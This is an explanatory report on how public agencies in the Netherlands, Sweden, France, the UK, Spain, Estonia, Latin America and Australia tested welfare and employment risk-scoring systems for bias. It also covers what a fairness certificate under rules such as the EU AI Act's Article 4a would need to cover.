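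The state accepted liability for further harm in April 2026. Staff had selected nearly 25,000 students for home visits between 2012 and 2023, according to Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026). The state will offer €500 to those who were visited but not penalised, and €2,000 plus interest to those who had to pay a fine or return money. The ministry expects this to cost another €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to take until 2030. In June 2026 a Dutch state commission recommended that public bodies stop using data-driven profiling altogether, according to Cursor's *State Commission*.

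### Article 4a of the EU AI Act

The EU has since made it easier to use sensitive data to look for bias. The AI Act originally allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. It took effect on 27 July 2026. The change may not help with a formula as simple as DUO's, which might not count as AI under the Act.

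The use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias. For deployers, and for providers of systems that are not high-risk, the bias must also be likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The full text, in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets six further conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
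2. The organisation puts technical limits on reuse and applies state-of-the-art security, including replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or has access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
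6. Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The fourth condition could make independent certification difficult. Read literally, it prevents an agency from relying on Article 4a to share the data with an outside assessor. The assessor would have to check the agency's own calculations or use totals from a statistics office. The fifth condition might also require the agency to collect the data again for each recertification.

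Article 4a allows a welfare agency that buys a risk-scoring system to test it for ethnic bias, but states that this extended permission does not create any obligation to do so.

### The privacy objection

A benefits agency that collects data on ethnicity or disability to prevent discrimination could later misuse the data, much as the Dutch tax administration misused data on nationality. The data could also leak, and claimants who depend on the agency for their income may not feel free to refuse when it asks about their religion or health.

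The EU's two data protection bodies, the EDPB and the EDPS, responded to the proposed article in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They supported the extension but wanted strict limits to prevent abuse, according to Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Mondaq reports that they wanted such processing allowed only where the risk of harm from bias was "sufficiently serious". The final article names the kinds of harm that count but does not use that phrase.

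The EU replies in the regulation's preamble that detecting bias is a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination. Its example is scoring tools for permits and licences, which could exclude some groups from public services. The DUO case supports this argument. The agency discriminated even though it held no data on migration background, and the lack of data made the discrimination harder to see.

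A statistics office can largely address both concerns, because the agency never learns any individual's background. The choice is harder in countries without suitable registers and for characteristics that no register records.

### What a certificate can claim about an untested characteristic

If nobody has tested a system for disability bias, its certificate should be marked "not tested for disability". The audits of DUO measured migration background, so they could not support any claim about disabled students. Some disabled students may live near their parents because they need care, and the formula would have counted this against them. Amnesty International's briefing on the same system, *Netherlands*, concludes that the system also discriminated by socio-economic status, which the migration totals do not measure either.

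When an assessor has only indirect evidence, the wording of the certificate should reflect that.

| Evidence | What the certificate can state |
|---|---|
| Totals from a statistics office | The gap between groups as the office defines them |
| A survey, names or postcodes | An estimated gap, with the method and its likely error |
| A search for clusters | Which kinds of claimants the system flags most, but not whether they belong to a protected group |
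| None | That the assessor did not test the characteristic |

A single overall score cannot show these distinctions. Under India's standard, a system could get a Fairness Score of 0.95 for sex and age even if no one has checked how it treats disabled claimants.

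## What audits of working public systems have found

To check a benefit system for discrimination, an auditor needs the model, the results of investigations and data on each person's demographic group, but outsiders rarely get all three. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* explains that the newsroom's journalists had obtained working code for welfare risk scores in France and the Netherlands, but no records of which flagged people had broken the rules. In Sweden, they got the results of investigations but never saw the model.

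### Sweden's scoring of parents

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency compensates parents who take time off work to care for a sick child. In 2013 it introduced a machine-learning model that gave applicants a risk score, and a high enough score automatically triggered an investigation.

The agency refused a freedom-of-information request about its risk scoring in October 2021 and kept refusing for three years, arguing that the details would help fraudsters. As a test, the journalists asked for figures that the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it called those confidential too. The inspectorate that supervises the agency instead gave the journalists the dataset behind its 2018 conclusion that the model did not ensure equal treatment, a conclusion the agency disputed.

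The data cover 6,129 people investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had drawn the other 1,047 at random. The random sample made it possible to estimate false positive rates. For example, men made up 43.94 per cent of the sample, so about 430,000 of the 977,730 applicants were probably men. The share of sampled men who had made no mistakes then gave an estimate of how many such men had applied. The false positive rate for men was the number of men without mistakes whom the model had flagged, divided by that estimate.

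The model selected only about one applicant in 190, so all the rates are tiny. The ratios between groups are more informative.

| Ratio between groups | Women to men | Foreign to Swedish background | No degree to degree | Below to above median income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of selection | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Chance of selection for people without mistakes | 1.7 | 2.4 | Over 3 | Over 3 |
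| Share of flags that were right | 0.93 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.09 |

The disparity for women is the hardest to defend. The model selected women more often than men, but women in the random sample made no more mistakes, so a difference in base rates cannot explain the disparity. The model's flags on women were also slightly less likely to be right.

The measures conflict for people with a foreign background, meaning those born abroad or with two parents born abroad. An agency that prefers predictive parity could point out that flags on this group were right more often than flags on others. But an honest applicant from the group was 2.4 times as likely to face an investigation as an honest applicant from outside it. Lighthouse Reports also compared each group's share of the mistakes in the random sample with its share of the people flagged. People with a foreign background made up a larger share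 of the people flagged than of the mistakes, so a higher rate of mistakes would not fully explain the gap.

The data are from 2017 and cover only one benefit. The inspectorate supplied a separate table for each characteristic, so the journalists could not examine combinations of characteristics, such as women with a foreign background. Without the model, they also could not tell which inputs caused the gaps.

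The data do not separate honest mistakes from fraud, and the agency's public estimates of fraud have a similar weakness. Its caseworkers checked a random sample of applications and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2 per cent of them. The agency counted every application with two or more such days as fraud, although nobody had investigated intent. That rule classed nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes as fraud. A cut-off of four days would have reduced the share to just over 6 per cent.

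### The Swedish agency's own fairness test

After the inspectorate's criticism, the agency designed a procedure for checking its models:

1. Compare each group's share of the people the model selected with its share of a random sample. The group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points.
2. If a group fails, compare its share of the people selected with its share of the correct flags. It fails again if the two differ by more than 10 points.
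3. If a group fails both steps, a unit in the legal department decides whether the agency can use the model anyway.

The journalists applied the two statistical steps to the 2017 data. People with higher education were the only group to fail the first step, because their share had halved, and every group passed the second. The agency could therefore have approved the model without changes.

The limits are very loose. Men made up 44 per cent of the random sample, so they would fail the first step only if their share of the people selected fell to 22 per cent. Just above 22 per cent, both sexes would pass even though a woman would be almost 2.8 times as likely as a man to be investigated.

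The second step can miss a problem even when every flag on a minority's members is wrong. If the minority makes up 10 per cent of the people selected, its share of the correct flags is zero, exactly 10 points lower. The group still passes because the procedure requires a difference of more than 10 points to fail it.

The agency did not dispute the journalists' analysis. It argued that selection for investigation is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision, and said its models were more accurate than random selection. That may well be true, but a model can be more accurate than random selection and still flag women who have done nothing wrong. The agency confirmed that it uses the fairness procedure but would not publish the results.

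### Why Sweden stopped using the model

The journalists published their findings with the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* in November 2024. In June 2025 the data protection authority, IMY, opened an investigation. Its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, mentions the Lighthouse article as one of the reasons.

In September the agency told the regulator that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier. IMY closed the case on 18 November without ruling on whether the scoring was lawful. In *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY explained that it closed the case because the processing it had meant to examine had ended and the agency had no plans to resume it.

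An agency spokesperson gave a different reason for stopping, saying it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU AI Act, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The agency saw no need to bring the model back because employers now send it absence data and other information. Absence data are better evidence than a risk score because they help show whether a parent was off work. They can still be wrong or belong to someone else, as with the database errors in Telangana and South Africa.

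Sweden is still pursuing risk scoring. In March 2026 its social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, told the government that it had used risk profiles for more than ten years and was testing a new one. The agency's *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026) describes a pilot that combines risk-based selection with network analysis to find the small group of people who, by the agency's estimate, account for most deliberate wrong payments. The agency says it assesses the risk of discrimination before putting such AI systems into use.

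The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026), published that same month, was less reassuring. It examined seven agencies, including the Social Insurance Agency, and found that they mostly waited for complaints and were unsure which methods data protection law allowed them to use to look for discrimination. Complaints are a poor substitute for checking directly. The full audit found only two proven cases of ethnic discrimination at these agencies between 2015 and 2025.

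The Swedish government agreed that discrimination could go undetected. In August 2026 it announced that the Equality Ombudsman would help agencies look for risks of discrimination, including those from AI. The ombudsman has until March 2028 to report back, according to the government's *Riksrevisionens rapport om statens arbete för att motverka risker för etnisk diskriminering* (2026).

### France and the United Kingdom

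France's family benefits agency, CNAF, also scores recipients to decide whom to check. In November 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published the source code of two older versions of its formula. The factors that raised a person's score included a low income, unemployment, living in a poor neighbourhood, and working while receiving a disability allowance.

The code shows what counts against a recipient, but not how often the agency wrongly suspected people. In October 2024 La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty International and 13 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring.

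The United Kingdom's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag possible fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which people can ask for while they wait for their first payment. In February 2024 the department itself tested how the model treated different groups. It found statistically significant disparities, both in whom the model referred for checks and in the outcomes, for every protected characteristic it analysed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality.

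The department released the assessment only after a freedom-of-information request from the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The assessment left out race, sex, religion and sexual orientation. The gaps it found may be small, since statistical significance does not measure size.

The department saw no immediate concern about discrimination, partly because an official always makes the final decision. The Swedish agency made the same argument in its defence. According to Computer Weekly, civil rights groups were still criticising the department in July 2025 for a "worrying lack of transparency" about AI in the benefits system.

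### Five years of decisions at a Barcelona job agency

An auditor with an agency's cooperation can examine much more than the software. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) followed jobseekers through the whole process at Barcelona Activa, a city agency that finds candidates for employers. The audit covers about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between September 2017 and September 2022.

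When an employer submits a vacancy, agency staff turn the requirements into search terms and search TalentClue, a commercial platform. They then review the profiles it returns and draw up a shortlist for the employer. Neither the agency nor the auditor could see how TalentClue matches and ranks people.

Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlisting rates for different kinds of job were less even, which an auditor who compared only these two figures would have missed.

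| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men for low-paid and part-time work but fell below the four-fifths threshold for mid-salary and full-time jobs. The vacancies the agency matched with women had minimum salaries averaging €1,147 a year less than those it matched with men. The gap was in the same direction in 15 of 20 sectors, so the choice of sector does not explain all of it.

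The audit could not establish the cause. The data contained no information on qualifications or work experience, and nearly a quarter of the records did not give the person's gender. TalentClue lets staff filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did, so the agency could not rule out direct discrimination by its employees.

Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the data, although this group makes up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. The agency may have failed to reach older people or screened them out, or someone may have removed them from the dataset. Galdón-Clavell counts even removal from the dataset as a finding, because it would prevent an auditor from checking how the agency treats older people.

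The results for some small groups are much less reliable. For example, the audit puts the group from outside the EU at 242 people and the share of them that the agency forwarded to employers at 0.077 per cent. That would be about a fifth of one person, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18 to 9 per cent. Halving both sexes' rates would by itself have cut the gap to about 3.3 points, so something else must have changed too. The records show no deliberate attempt to narrow the gap.

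### The unpublished audit of a child-welfare model

Galdón-Clavell's organisation, Eticas, had earlier audited a national system in Latin America used to identify children in need of protection. The ministry for social and family policy uses it to send monthly lists of high-risk children to local offices in pilot areas. The international institution that funded the system requested the audit, and the auditors got broad access to the data under a confidentiality agreement. They delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes the findings for the first time, without naming the country.

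The model combined 280 variables on 3.9 million children, from sources such as school, census and criminal records. The developers described its output as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but it predicted whether a child would enter a programme that separates children from their families. The developers tried five targets and chose this one because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer serious harm without ever entering such a programme, for instance because their case never reaches the authorities or the programme has no place for them.

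The reported performance was also misleading. The developers reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, which means that the model will rank a randomly chosen child who was later separated above one who was not 94 per cent of the time. But the ministry sends alerts only for the top 5 per cent of scores, and at that cut-off the model missed 27 per cent of the children who were later separated.

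Separation affects about 3 in every 1,000 children, or about 11,700 of the 3.9 million. If the ministry used the system for all 3.9 million, it would send alerts for 195,000 children, of whom about 8,500, or roughly 1 in 23, would be true cases. It would miss the other 3,200. A caseworker who hears "94 per cent" would be unlikely to expect so many false alerts or missed cases.

The auditors found that children who were citizens got high-risk ratings 1.62 times as often as foreign children. Many foreign children lack a national identity number and so are probably missing from the records. Indigenous children got high-risk ratings about 1.3 times as often as others. The developers had left indigenous status out of the model, which didn't prevent this disparity and made it harder to monitor. The auditors recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only.

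The model also had 40 variables about mothers and only 15 about fathers. Predicted risk rose as parents' education and local incomes fell, which supports Eticas's early concern that the model would mainly detect poverty. The developers had excluded two groups from training and testing, 16- and 17-year-olds and children without information on their parents, yet the system scored both every month.

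This account comes from the auditors alone, and readers cannot check it against the original report. Eticas also sells audits and argues that funders should require more of them. Still, the criticisms are specific, and several concern basic errors that another auditor with the same access could easily confirm.

### Three Estonian systems without bias checks

Estonia has more than 140 uses of AI in government. The country's Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner's Office worked with ministries, Tallinn University of Technology and others to find out how agencies check such systems for discrimination. The office's *Report on Auditing Discrimination and Bias Within Estonian Public Sector ADM Systems* (2024) covers a network of government chatbots, automatic border gates and OTT, a model used by the unemployment fund.

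OTT learns from five years of records to predict whether a jobseeker will find work within a year. Its inputs include gender, education and health restrictions, much like those of the Austrian jobseeker algorithm. Counsellors see the prediction but jobseekers do not, and nobody tells jobseekers that AI contributed to the advice they get.

None of the three systems had a specific tool for detecting bias or an equality impact assessment. The unemployment fund had found no cases of discrimination and thought human counsellors would prevent it. The experts the project consulted had never considered the subject before. They thought discrimination could happen only in a final decision, so they overlooked the effect a prediction can have earlier.

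The project relied on documents, interviews and written questions and did not test the data. It found that nobody was looking for bias in OTT, but it could not establish whether OTT was biased. *Towards fair AI in Estonia's public service* (Joamets, 2025), a later article from the same project, still describes Estonia as lacking tailored tools for finding and preventing bias.

### The cases compared

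| System | Who examined it, and with what | Main finding | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish parental benefit | Journalists, with 2017 investigation results from an inspectorate | Honest women were 1.7 times as likely as honest men to be flagged | The agency stopped using the model in 2025 |
| French family benefits | A campaign group, with old source code | Low income and unemployment raised the score | 15 organisations went to court in 2024 |
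| UK Universal Credit advances | The department itself, with its own data | Significant disparities on every characteristic analysed | A charity obtained the assessment |
| Barcelona job agency | An outside auditor, with five years of records | Equal hiring overall, but fewer women shortlisted for full-time and mid-salary jobs | The gap had narrowed by 2022, for unknown reasons |
| Latin American child welfare | An outside auditor, with broad access to the data | The model predicted family separation and missed 27 per cent of cases | Nobody published the report |
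| Estonian jobseeker model | An equality body and its partners, with interviews and documents | No checks for bias | The project set out to develop guidelines and a checklist |

### What a test before launch would have caught

A test before launch could have found most of the faults in the Latin American model. The developers already had the data to calculate the detection rate at the real cut-off, and they knew which children they had left out of training. A reviewer who asked what the model predicted would have learned that it predicted separation, which is not the same as harm. Only the disparity for indigenous children required information from outside the model to detect.

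Sweden's agency could have found the gap between men and women just as early by running the model on a previous year's applicants and counting how many of each sex it would select, which requires no investigations. A random sample would then have shown whether women made more mistakes. But measuring the gap would not have been enough to stop the model, because the model would have passed the agency's own thresholds.

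In France, a reviewer could have seen the effect of low income and unemployment by reading the formula. The British department could have estimated in advance which groups its model would refer most often, but it could not have known how the checks would turn out until officials had done some. A limited trial can provide that information, and Amsterdam dropped its Smart Check fraud model after one.

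A test of TalentClue before launch would have missed most of what the Barcelona audit found. It could have revealed the filters for sex and age, but not whether staff would use them or whom they would leave off a shortlist. A pre-launch test of the Dutch student-finance agency's formula would likewise have missed part of the disparity there, because staff added to what the formula produced.

### What came to light only through outside pressure

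In Sweden and the United Kingdom, official bodies found the disparities before the public heard the details. Sweden's inspectorate published its conclusion in 2018, but the agency rejected it and used the model for seven more years. The British department measured its own disparities, but the public learned of them through a freedom-of-information request. A duty to publish results would have made the most difference in these two cases.

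It is harder to say whether outside pressure ended the Swedish scoring. The agency withdrew the model within about two months of the regulator opening its case, but attributed the decision to the AI Act. By then, it was under pressure from journalists, the regulator and the new law.

The French formula became public because campaigners asked for it. In Barcelona and Estonia, by contrast, the public bodies cooperated with the people examining their systems, but neither examination began as a routine agency check.

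The Latin American audit took place because a funder insisted on it, but the funder's pressure did not extend to publication. The auditors do not know whether the ministry has corrected any of the faults, and they assume the system is still scoring children.

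## Why a system that passes can still treat people unfairly

A fairness test covers one version of a system, at one cut-off, on one set of cases. The result may no longer hold if any of these changes. Testing only the model also leaves out how staff treat the cases it flags and whether the rule behind the system is lawful. Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, passed its bias test before launch and then showed new disparities in its first months of use.

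### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

In Amsterdam, caseworkers read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit applicants at home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city mainly wanted to keep people from going into debt by receiving money they would later have to repay.

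Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes an unusually careful project. The developers chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to its 15 inputs, which included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. They left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and any application that scored above 0.56 counted as worth investigating.

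The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, advised the city to stop, arguing that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent and that screening everyone was disproportionate. The city removed some inputs the council had criticised, such as year of birth, and carried on.

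### The first bias and how the city corrected it

Amsterdam ran its original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. To measure fairness, the city divided the number of wrong flags in each group by the total number of people in that group. This measure is practical because it requires outcomes only for flagged applications. But the original model's figures in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* show that it can understate the risk to people who have done nothing wrong.

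| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.53 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.29 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.70 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.84 |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged about 30 per cent more often than Dutch applicants, but among people with nothing to investigate, the difference was 70 per cent. The figures imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch group and 47 per cent of the Dutch group had applications worth investigating. A smaller proportion of the non-Dutch group could therefore be flagged wrongly, which made the difference look smaller by the city's measure.

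The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

To correct the nationality bias, the developers reweighted the training data. For example, if 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants were worth investigating, counting each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83 would make both totals 50. The remaining 60 Western applicants would count as 0.83 each and the remaining 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25 each, so those totals would also be 50. The model would then no longer learn that non-Western applicants are more often worth investigating.

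In tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, as the city wanted. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew. So did the disadvantage for full-time parents, which the city did not know about because it had not checked whether applicants had children.

### The live pilot

From April to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on real applicants. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), a Dutch legal article on risk profiling, reports from the city's evaluation that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26 per cent. The table shows whom each process was more likely to flag wrongly.

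| | Caseworkers | Original model | Reweighted model in tests | Reweighted model in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| Sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

The bias had reversed, and the model now resembled the caseworkers it was meant to improve on. Lighthouse Reports could not establish why. Human judgement also complicates the result. Staff decided which past applications counted as worth investigating, a label the city admitted was open to interpretation, and they also decided which of the pilot's flags were wrong.

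The training data helps explain why the model flagged so many people. More than half the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Suppose the true shares were 50 per cent in training and 7 per cent in use. A score at the cut-off, 0.56, means odds of 56 to 44, or 1.27, in the training data. Adjusting for the rarer outcome gives odds of 1.27 × 7/93 = 0.096, or a probability of about 9 per cent. The model would then flag someone at the cut-off despite a 91 per cent chance that there was nothing to investigate. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but it might not have removed the new bias.

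The gap between women and men could be due to chance. If equal numbers of women and men applied and 60 per cent of flags were wrong, the model wrongly flagged about 135 women and 110 men. With numbers that small, women's risk of being wrongly flagged could be anywhere from 3 per cent lower than men's to 54 per cent higher (95 per cent confidence interval).

The accounts also differ on whether the model worked. The city's evaluation, as summarised on Openresearch.amsterdam, found that the model appeared to outperform the old method and that false positives fell, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists found that investigations mostly increased and that the chance of finding a problem barely changed. The pilot's design made this hard to settle because the model replaced the caseworkers' first screening, leaving no parallel human decisions for comparison.

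The journalists' own analysis has limits too. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran their tests itself and returned totals. The city could not fully reproduce its earlier results, but the differences did not change the main findings.

### Failed fairness or successful testing

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. Amsterdam had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, on a system it hoped would save €2.4 million a year.

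Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thinks the idea was bad from the start and that no testing could have saved it. Before the pilot, he warned that correcting the bias against migrants in general could still leave migrant women worse off. Nobody has shown whether it did, because the totals the city gave the journalists cover one characteristic at a time. De Zwart also questioned whether a government should judge people by predictions at all, an objection that equal error rates would not answer. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) similarly argues that risk profiling endangers the presumption of innocence and the right to a fair trial, and reduces public trust in government.

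Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the city was right to run the experiment and wanted another 12 months to improve the model. On this reading, testing worked because the city measured bias in real use, found a problem and withdrew the system before it could affect many more people. In the Dutch student-finance case, the same process took more than ten years.

The pilot supports de Koning on the value of testing in use, but gives much less support to testing before launch, which had produced a pass. If an assessor had certified the reweighted model in the spring of 2023 based on its results, the certificate would have been misleading within months.

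The city's reason for stopping is also hard to turn into a standard. Çapkurt points out that nobody can exclude bias with certainty, so the real questions are how much is acceptable and how to reduce it. A certifier would have to set the acceptable level before seeing the results. It would also have to say how much evidence it needs, or a fair system could fail on the basis of a small pilot and an unfair one could pass.

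### Decisions made without software

Bias remained after the city stopped Smart Check, because the applications went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own measurements, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

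This comparison is fair, but few agencies have the figures to make it. A fairness standard could require them to measure the existing process the same way as the software that would replace it. Software should not pass just because it is less biased than the caseworkers, for the same reason that a biased baseline made a poor reference point in India's Nishpaksh tool. An agency could also avoid choosing whom to check. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every applicant at home, which treated groups equally but intruded on everyone. Random checks, which the student-finance agency adopted, intrude on fewer people and still give everyone the same chance of a visit.

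### What caseworkers do with a score

The score can influence the person checking a case, even though agencies often say that a person makes the final decision. Çapkurt describes this happening in the Dutch childcare benefits system. The staff who checked high-scoring applications knew that the model had rated the applications as risky but not why. Some told investigators from PwC that they may have searched the documents extra carefully to confirm the high score. A closer search is more likely to find an error, which then appears to prove the model right.

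*Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026), an article on fraud detection in US agencies, treats such over-reliance as a predictable result of working under pressure and recommends that pilots and audits test how people use the tools. An assessor could give staff a mix of flagged and unflagged applications to review, first with the flags hidden and later with them visible. If staff find more faults in comparable files when they can see a flag, the flag is affecting their judgement.

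Amsterdam had tried to prevent this. Staff who received a flagged application worked through six questions, including whether the three most influential inputs clearly pointed to a problem. They also had training and help interpreting the data. These precautions were sensible, but only a comparison like the one above could have shown whether they worked.

Agencies can also reuse scores for purposes that a fairness test of the original use would not cover. The Dutch childcare scores reached the tax administration's fraud team, and staff used the scores of more than 9,000 people when looking for organised fraud. In one set of joint projects with other agencies, the benefits office put forward 561 suspicious addresses, 56 of them only because of a high score. The tax administration also trained other models on the scores. For some of these uses, the records were too poor for PwC to determine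 whether people lost benefits as a result.

### Robodebt and the lawfulness of the rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a system could treat groups alike and still be unlawful. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with income data from the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the scheme averaged a person's income over a longer period and demanded repayment wherever the average exceeded what they had reported.

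Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her average for the year is A$1,000 a fortnight. If the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, a calculation based on that average reduces her benefit to A$200. She then appears to have been overpaid by A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights, and she receives a demand for A$5,200 that she does not owe.

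As with the South African database checks, comparing men and women would have shown no problem if the errors fell evenly on both. Changing the claimant's sex or ethnicity would not have changed the debt either. If irregular work was more common in one group, the comparison would have shown a gap, but closing that gap would not have made the calculation lawful.

An assessor could also have exposed the problem by comparing a sample of debts with payslips or by asking for the legal basis of averaging, though the second check would have required access to the government's internal advice. The BBC's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme* reports that a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later found that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The commission also heard that the scheme had led to at least three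 suicides. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a later government accused its predecessors of ignoring years of warnings from legal experts and public servants, and put the number of victims at more than 500,000. The Independent gives a lower figure of more than 440,000.

The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. The Conversation reports that a year later the government agreed to repay A$751 million in unlawfully collected debts, plus A$112 million in interest. The victims negotiated without some of the most important evidence. Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) explains that this evidence emerged only at the royal commission, because it had not been relevant to the original legal claim. The victims appealed the settlement, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in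 compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

Smart Check probably had a sounder legal basis. Çapkurt notes that the highest Dutch court for social security cases lets agencies use risk profiling under their general power to investigate if they can explain to people why they were checked. Amsterdam told applicants about the algorithm on the application form and let them opt out, but nobody did. It is unclear whether the city told people why the model had flagged them, so even this careful project might have failed the legal test.

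### How a certified system changes

A new disparity can appear even if an agency doesn't change its software. Suppose a model flags 5 per cent of honest claimants with steady work and 20 per cent of those with irregular work, whatever their ethnicity. If a fifth of both the majority and the minority have irregular work, the false positive rate is 8 per cent for each group. If layoffs then raise the minority's share to three-fifths, its false positive rate rises to 14 per cent while the majority's stays at 8 per cent.

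Moving the cut-off can have the same effect. A model might flag 2 per cent of honest claimants in both groups at a cut-off of 0.8, but 5 per cent of one group and 12 per cent of the other at 0.6. An agency that gets money for extra investigators may well lower the cut-off to give them enough cases, and staff might not think of this as changing the system.

Updates are easier to notice but can have unexpected effects. When the developers of Smart Check changed only the weights for nationality, the result for parents got worse. An assessor who retested only nationality would have recorded an improvement.

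### What a certificate would have to cover

A useful certificate would therefore cover the whole process, from the legal basis of the rule to the final decisions on claims. Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that an audit that starts after an agency has chosen its goal may certify an unequal policy. They want auditors to ask who chose the goal, what the alternatives were and who can contest a decision. An assessor of Smart Check could have asked, as de Zwart did, why Amsterdam did not look for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The city has since taken a small step in that direction. Since July 2025 it has used software that identifies which requests for local tax relief qualify, according to Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, but people still have to apply first.

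The certificate would also have to name the changes that require a new test.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Different claimants or new benefit rules | Error rates for each group on recent claims |
| A new cut-off | Error rates for each group at that cut-off |
| Retraining or a software update | Every characteristic, including those the change was not meant to affect |
| New instructions for staff | How staff treat flags, and the final decisions for each group |
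| A new use for the scores | The new use, as a separate system |
| A court ruling or credible legal warning | The legal basis, before any further statistics |

Assessors can apply such triggers only if they know about the changes. Ragnedda and Ruiu recommend that public contracts guarantee access to change logs and incident reports and allow independent testing. An agency that builds its own software would need an equivalent internal rule.

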